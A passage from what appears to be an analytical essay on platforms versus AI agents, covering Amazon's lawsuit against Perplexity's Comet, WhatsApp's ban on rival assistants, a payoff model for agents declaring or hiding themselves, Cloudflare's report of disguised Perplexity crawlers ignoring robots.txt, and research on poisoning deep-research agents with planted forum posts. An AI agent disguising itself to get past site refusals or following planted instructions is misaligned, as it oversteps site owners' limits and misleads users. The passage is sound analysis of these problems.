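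The same rule could stop people from investigating platforms. In 2016 ProPublica used software that simulated a non-Prime Amazon shopper and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Researchers used browser automation to show that Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.

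On competition, EFF argues that companies have used hacking law against price comparison for decades, with Southwest, Ryanair and Craigslist among those that sued. It cites an estimate that undermining airfare comparison costs travellers $7.3 billion a year. When EFF filed its brief in April, Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covered only products sold on Amazon, so a customer who wanted to compare Amazon with a local bicycle shop needed a different assistant. The competition argument at least partly persuaded the court. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

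EFF is less convincing when it points out that anyone can see most of Amazon's pages without logging in, and that the Ninth Circuit held in hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) that scraping public pages isn't unauthorised access. That protects an agent that compares prices, but not one that opens an order history or checks out, and those were the pages that worried Chesney. For those pages, Perplexity had to argue that the user was the one who entered.

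None of this is a reason for Comet not to identify itself as an agent. A customer's right to choose an agent is compatible with a shop's interest in knowing that it is dealing with one, as long as the shop doesn't use that knowledge to exclude the agent. A court can't easily order both sides to accept those terms in a hacking case, where the only question is whether the defendant broke in.

### What a platform can still plead

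Breach of contract is the obvious claim, but a platform can bring it only against someone who agreed to the contract. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to its users, not to companies like Perplexity. Read literally, those conditions put the customer who used the agent in breach. Amazon would look foolish suing its customers, though it could close their accounts.

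Amazon could instead claim that Perplexity interfered with its customer contracts by knowingly getting customers to break them. Amazon's letters to Perplexity would help prove that Perplexity knew. Damage would be harder to prove, since a customer who buys through Comet still pays Amazon.

Platforms can win contract claims even when hacking claims fail. hiQ, which had won the right to scrape public LinkedIn profiles, later lost because its scraping and use of fake profiles broke LinkedIn's user agreement. The December 2022 judgment included $500,000 and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray. Contract claims are harder to win against a company that avoids creating accounts. In January 2024, a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public data while logged out.

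Trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with somebody's property, can apply to servers. In California the owner has to show actual damage to the system or a real loss of its use. An agent that opens 12 pages to buy brake pads causes neither. A crawler that takes up so much of a forum's server that members can't open old threads might cause both. The claim therefore suits volunteer-run sites better than it suits Amazon, if they can afford a lawyer and find out whose crawler it is.

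Reddit has used several of these claims together. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court for breach of contract, trespass, interference with its contracts, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed this. Such claims are difficult because Reddit's users own what they write. In 2024 another federal judge dismissed X's claims over scraped posts, partly because X was trying to use its terms to control copying, which copyright law governs. This objection is less of a threat to Amazon, because its complaint is mainly about software acting in accounts, not copied text.

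In October 2025 Reddit tried another route, suing Perplexity and three companies that supply scraped data. It alleged that they took Reddit posts from Google's search results by getting around Google's defences against scrapers. Reddit said it had planted a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that its contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. The claim rests on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted work. The Act lets anyone injured by the bypass sue, so Reddit argues that it doesn't need to own the posts. The defendants can answer that the defences were Google's and protect a search page anyone can open.

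Ordinary bot detection could become legally important if courts accept claims like Reddit's. A site that only asks agents to stay away, in robots.txt or its terms, has nothing for them to bypass. A site that requires a login or a human check has a better argument, but a court would still have to decide whether an agent that passes the check with its owner's help has bypassed it.

### When the platform has to justify the exclusion

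Amazon can still try to block Comet by technical means, and US antitrust law would give Perplexity little help, because it rarely requires a company to deal with a rival. European competition law is stricter with dominant companies. The main test so far has involved WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service.

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's official interface for businesses. From January 15, 2026, AI companies could no longer use it if their main offering there was a general-purpose assistant. A shop could still use a bot to answer questions about its products. OpenAI and Microsoft had to withdraw ChatGPT and Copilot, which people had messaged like any other contact. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app.

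Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area the same month, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures too. Brazil's competition authority also ordered a suspension.

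Meta said that chatbots strain systems built for businesses to message their customers, and that WhatsApp isn't an app store. Rivals can reach people through their own apps and websites, as ChatGPT has done without trouble. The authorities worried that people might settle on whichever assistant was already in the app they use every day, and that smaller rivals could lose their chance before an investigation ended. That argument is stronger for a new European assistant than for ChatGPT.

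Rival chatbots may strain Meta's systems, because a chatbot user can exchange far more messages than a shop's customer. But that strain would justify a limit or a charge more easily than a ban that leaves Meta's own assistant in place. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rival assistants in Europe for a year, for a fee on each message. At five cents a message, a user who gets 20 replies a day would cost the assistant's developer $30 a month, which is more than many people pay for a chatbot subscription. An authority that orders a platform to admit agents therefore also has to decide what the platform may charge them, because a high fee can keep them out just as a ban would.

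## How platform rules change what agent developers build

An agent developer has to decide whether its agent will identify itself to websites. Sites can easily block an agent that does. Otherwise, the agent gets in until a site detects it, and the developer may then face blocked networks, suspended customers or a lawsuit.

### When declaring pays

Let v be the value to the developer of one completed task. A platform blocks a share b of declared agents and catches a share d of undeclared ones. Each agent it catches costs the developer c, on top of the lost task. On average:

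value of declaring = (1 − b)v

value of hiding = (1 − d)v − dc

Declaring is the better choice when the first value is larger, which simplifies to bv < d(v + c). The table uses invented numbers, with v = 1 and c = 0.5.

| What the platform does | b | d | Declaring | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks most declared agents, catches few hidden ones | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Admits more declared agents | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
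| Catches more hidden agents | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Blocks every declared agent | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.55 |

In the first row, a developer does better by hiding the agent. The platform can reverse that by cutting b below 0.45, raising d above 0.4, or raising the penalty c above 1, which is more than the task is worth. Catching more hidden agents usually means wrongly flagging more people, so a platform that can tolerate some agents would do better to start by cutting b.

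If a platform bans all agents, developers gain nothing by declaring theirs. They either hide their agents or stay off the platform, and hiding stops being worthwhile only when the platform catches more than two-thirds of hidden agents. Perplexity faced this choice on Amazon when it refused to identify Comet's Assistant.

The model leaves out reputation, legal risk and repeated visits. A company with a reputation loses more than c if newspapers report that it disguises its agent, and a court may treat the disguise as evidence of bad faith. Agents also return to the same sites thousands of times, so a site can relax its limits for a declared agent with a good record and has more chances to recognise a hidden one.

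The model also assumes that a developer makes one choice and keeps to it. A developer could instead declare the agent first and disguise it only when a site refuses it, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing. In the first row, this earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55, or 0.73, which is more than either of the simpler choices earns, unless the refused request alerts the site.

### Cloudflare's accusation

*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues, August 2025) describes complaints from Cloudflare customers who said Perplexity could still reach their pages after they had blocked both of its named bots. To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and barred all bots from them in robots.txt. Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the sites' contents when Cloudflare staff asked about them.

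Some of the requests appeared to come from Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Across its network, Cloudflare attributed 20 to 25 million declared requests and 3 to 6 million disguised ones a day to Perplexity, so between 11% and 23% were disguised. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

Perplexity replied that the analysis was technically flawed. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* mentions an apparent mix-up with a third-party service that Perplexity uses. Daring Fireball (2025) quotes Perplexity's claim that Cloudflare had misattributed millions of requests and didn't understand modern AI assistants, but notes that ChatGPT behaved well in the same test.

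The mix-up could account for much of the traffic on other people's sites. It is a weaker explanation for the traffic on the test domains, because Perplexity's answers contained material from pages that disallowed all bots. If a supplier fetched those pages, it did so on Perplexity's behalf.

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) contrasts the bots of the early web, which indexed sites under the site owners' rules, with newer AI assistants. It argues that an assistant isn't crawling when it opens a page at the request of someone who could have opened it themselves. This is a decent reason to treat requested visits more leniently than bulk copying, but it doesn't justify disguising them, because a site has to recognise these visits to treat them leniently.

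Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules, available even to free customers, that block Perplexity's disguised requests. Delisting also puts at risk Perplexity's declared traffic, which was several times larger than its disguised traffic. That risk should deter developers who declare their bots at first and disguise them when refused access. It doesn't deter those who never declare their scrapers, because they have no verified status to lose.

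Cloudflare sells bot detection, so the episode also promoted its product. The company reported that its software had scored all the disguised requests it observed as automated, but this isn't a detection rate because Cloudflare couldn't count requests it had failed to recognise.

### What a developer gains by signing

Corral and colleagues cite OpenAI as a good example, partly because ChatGPT's agent signs its requests. Signing protects OpenAI from blame for impostors and makes sites that welcome the agent less likely to block it by accident.

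It is unknown whether signing lowers b overall. Corral and colleagues didn't measure how often sites admit signed agents, and a signature also lets a site that wants to block an agent do so more precisely. Good behavior won't help an agent at a shop that doesn't want any agents. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block OpenAI's and Google's agents as well.

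A forum could give developers a reason to sign their agents by offering signed agents something that unsigned ones don't get, such as ten times as many pages an hour. The forum risks little if it can withdraw the offer from one agent without affecting the rest.

### The pull towards the user's own machine

Platform rules also influence where developers run their agents. An agent that runs in the user's own browser is harder for sites to detect, and it has carried less legal risk since the August ruling in Amazon's case.

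Amazon's actions in the autumn add to the pull. Muse and Grok Bot, a personal agent from Elon Musk's xAI, both work from cloud computers. Amazon started blocking Muse on September 20, less than two weeks after its launch, and by October 15 a Grok Bot user had posted a screenshot of a similar warning, according to DoNews' *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026). Constantin reports that Amazon complains Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but Amazon evidently recognised it anyway.

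Still, cloud agents keep working when the owner closes the laptop, and they can serve owners who have only a phone. Meta and xAI had probably settled their designs before the August ruling, so agents that launch in 2027 will be a better test of how much the ruling influences design.

If developers move their agents onto users' machines, platforms will know less about their visitors. They'll no longer see the cloud addresses that identify many agents, and they'll probably see fewer signatures, since signing suits cloud agents better. Amazon's blocks may then have mostly removed the agents it could recognise.

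### Why operators flood forums

Unlike most of the developers above, who want to complete a task for a customer, operators who post fake recommendations on forums want a chatbot to repeat those recommendations.

Reddit is the website that AI search tools cite most. It appears in 11.3% of responses from ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, according to an estimate by the marketing software firm Semrush reported in eMarketer's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies*. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested how planted recommendations affect agents that search the web and write reports. They altered the search results the agents received, without posting anything on a real site, and couldn't fully test commercial products such as OpenAI's this way. Adding as few as 13 words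 to one page could be enough for the agents to cite the planted text in 38% to 51% of their reports on a topic.

The practice is called generative engine optimisation, and there is already an industry around it. In May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that they blamed companies using the forum to influence chatbots. The ban also stopped members from posting honest questions about hormone therapy there.

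Agents make planted posts cheap enough to be profitable. As an invented example, suppose 2% of planted posts end up in a chatbot's answers and each of those is worth $20 to the seller. The average post then earns 40 cents. A company that pays a person $5 to write each post loses money, while one whose agent writes them for ten cents each makes 30 cents a post.

Reddit has tried to make spam less rewarding by removing it sooner. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit's automated systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter and cut users' exposure to them by 20% from a year earlier. Reddit credits better tools for catching more spam and doesn't think the amount of spam has grown much.

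How quickly Reddit removes posts matters more than how many it removes. In the invented example, if Reddit removes three-quarters of the posts before any chatbot reads them, the operator only breaks even. If Reddit removes them a week later, chatbots may already have used them in answers. Shanzila Ahmed, whose agency ReachLLM helps brands appear in chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day and that Reddit had since taken some of the cited posts down. Ahmed keeps publishing so that chatbots always have something new to cite.

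Chatbot developers could also reduce the reward for manipulation. Zhang and colleagues found that ignoring user-written pages altogether stops the manipulation but makes the reports worse. As a less drastic remedy, Reddit could use its content deals with OpenAI and Google to mark recent posts as unreviewed, and the chatbots could wait a few days before relying on those posts. Answers about breaking news would suffer, but someone asking which supplement to buy can usually do without the latest posts.

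On January 15, 2026, X banned apps that reward people for posting, a business known in cryptocurrency as "InfoFi". According to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026), Nikita Bier blamed the apps for a flood of AI-written posts and replies. X cut off their access to its official interface, and Bier expected an improvement "once the bots realize they’re not getting paid anymore". Two of the products, Kaito's Yaps and Cookie DAO's Snaps, shut down at once, according to the OECD AI incident monitor's entry *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* (2026).

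The rule's advantage is that X doesn't have to work out which posts an agent wrote. In the model, the rule lowers v, which makes hiding less worthwhile no matter how bad the detector is. But it also took income from people who wrote their own posts. X still had to limit automated replies a month later and was still campaigning against chatbot spam in July. The rule didn't affect rewards that X doesn't control, such as a sale or a mention in ChatGPT.

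### Platforms with agents of their own

Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents and offers its own. Perplexity argued in the appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" customers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

Amazon has some good reasons to treat its own agent differently. It can read the agent's logs, fix its mistakes and switch it off, and customers don't have to give their passwords to another company. But Constantin also reports Amazon's complaint that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. Some customers would prefer that. Amazon could make its security case more convincing by publishing conditions for outside agents, such as signed requests and no stored passwords, and admitting any agent that met them.

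Several of the companies involved seem to favor open access on other companies' sites but not on their own. Meta wants Muse to shop at Amazon, but it shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp while keeping Meta AI there. Musk reacted to Amazon's block on Grok Bot by musing about starting a competitor, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026), but his own platform, X, threatens to suspend people who automate its website.

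When a platform favors its own agent, a small developer may never benefit from declaring its agent there, however well the agent behaves. Large developers can negotiate, and developers of any size can send customers elsewhere, as Musk suggested Grok Bot's users do. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, thinks Amazon's ban could be a rare opening for its competitors. If enough shoppers left, blocking agents would cost Amazon sales and give it a reason of its own to lower b.

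### Who should answer for the agent

The model assumes that the developer bears the penalty when a platform catches its agent, but often the customer does. Amazon warns in a pop-up that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use" and adds that its customers agreed to those conditions. On X, the user's account is the one at risk. If the developer bears only 0.1 of the 0.5 penalty, the value of hiding to the developer in the first row of the table rises from 0.55 to 0.67. Angry customers may leave, which shifts some of the loss back to the developer, but only after the customers have been harmed.

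A promise to compensate users moves some of that cost back sooner. On October 15, 2026, Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that if Grok Bot botches a purchase or leaks a card number, "SpaceX will make you whole". Jornal 24 Horas' *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok* (2026) reproduces the post. RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026) notes that Musk gave no details and that the company's policy makes the user responsible. Customers would be unwise to count on the post until the policy changes.

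The promise also wouldn't cover every kind of loss. A week earlier, Ancell (2026) had reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that Grok Bot exposed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's workplace chat, after several agents shared one cloud computer. Nobody had bought anything or leaked a card. If the product put those agents on one machine by default, the developer could have prevented the leak for every customer at once. If Mac's company chose the arrangement after a clear warning, it should bear more of the blame.

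The same reasoning puts the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it in many other cases. Someone who tells an agent to praise a lamp on 40 forums should answer for the spam. If an agent orders three pairs of brake pads when asked for one, or obeys instructions hidden in a web page, the developer is better placed than the user to fix the fault. A shop should answer to customers for its own customer service agent, because a customer who gets a false answer has only asked a question.

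If developers were liable for everything, a company might let its agent visit only sites that had signed a contract, which would suit Amazon but exclude a hobby forum. Volunteers who publish free agent software such as OpenClaw have no revenue to pay claims from and can't control what strangers do with it. They could reasonably be responsible only for safe defaults and honest warnings, while operators are responsible for whatever they change. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute switched off the developers' misuse filters before its July tests, it took on much of the responsibility for what followed.

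Any such division depends on knowing what happened. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* notes that the records of an agent's conduct may be split among the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. A customer accused of ordering three sets of brake pads may have no copy of the model's steps. The developer usually has a copy, so it should have to produce it or accept that the customer asked for only one set.
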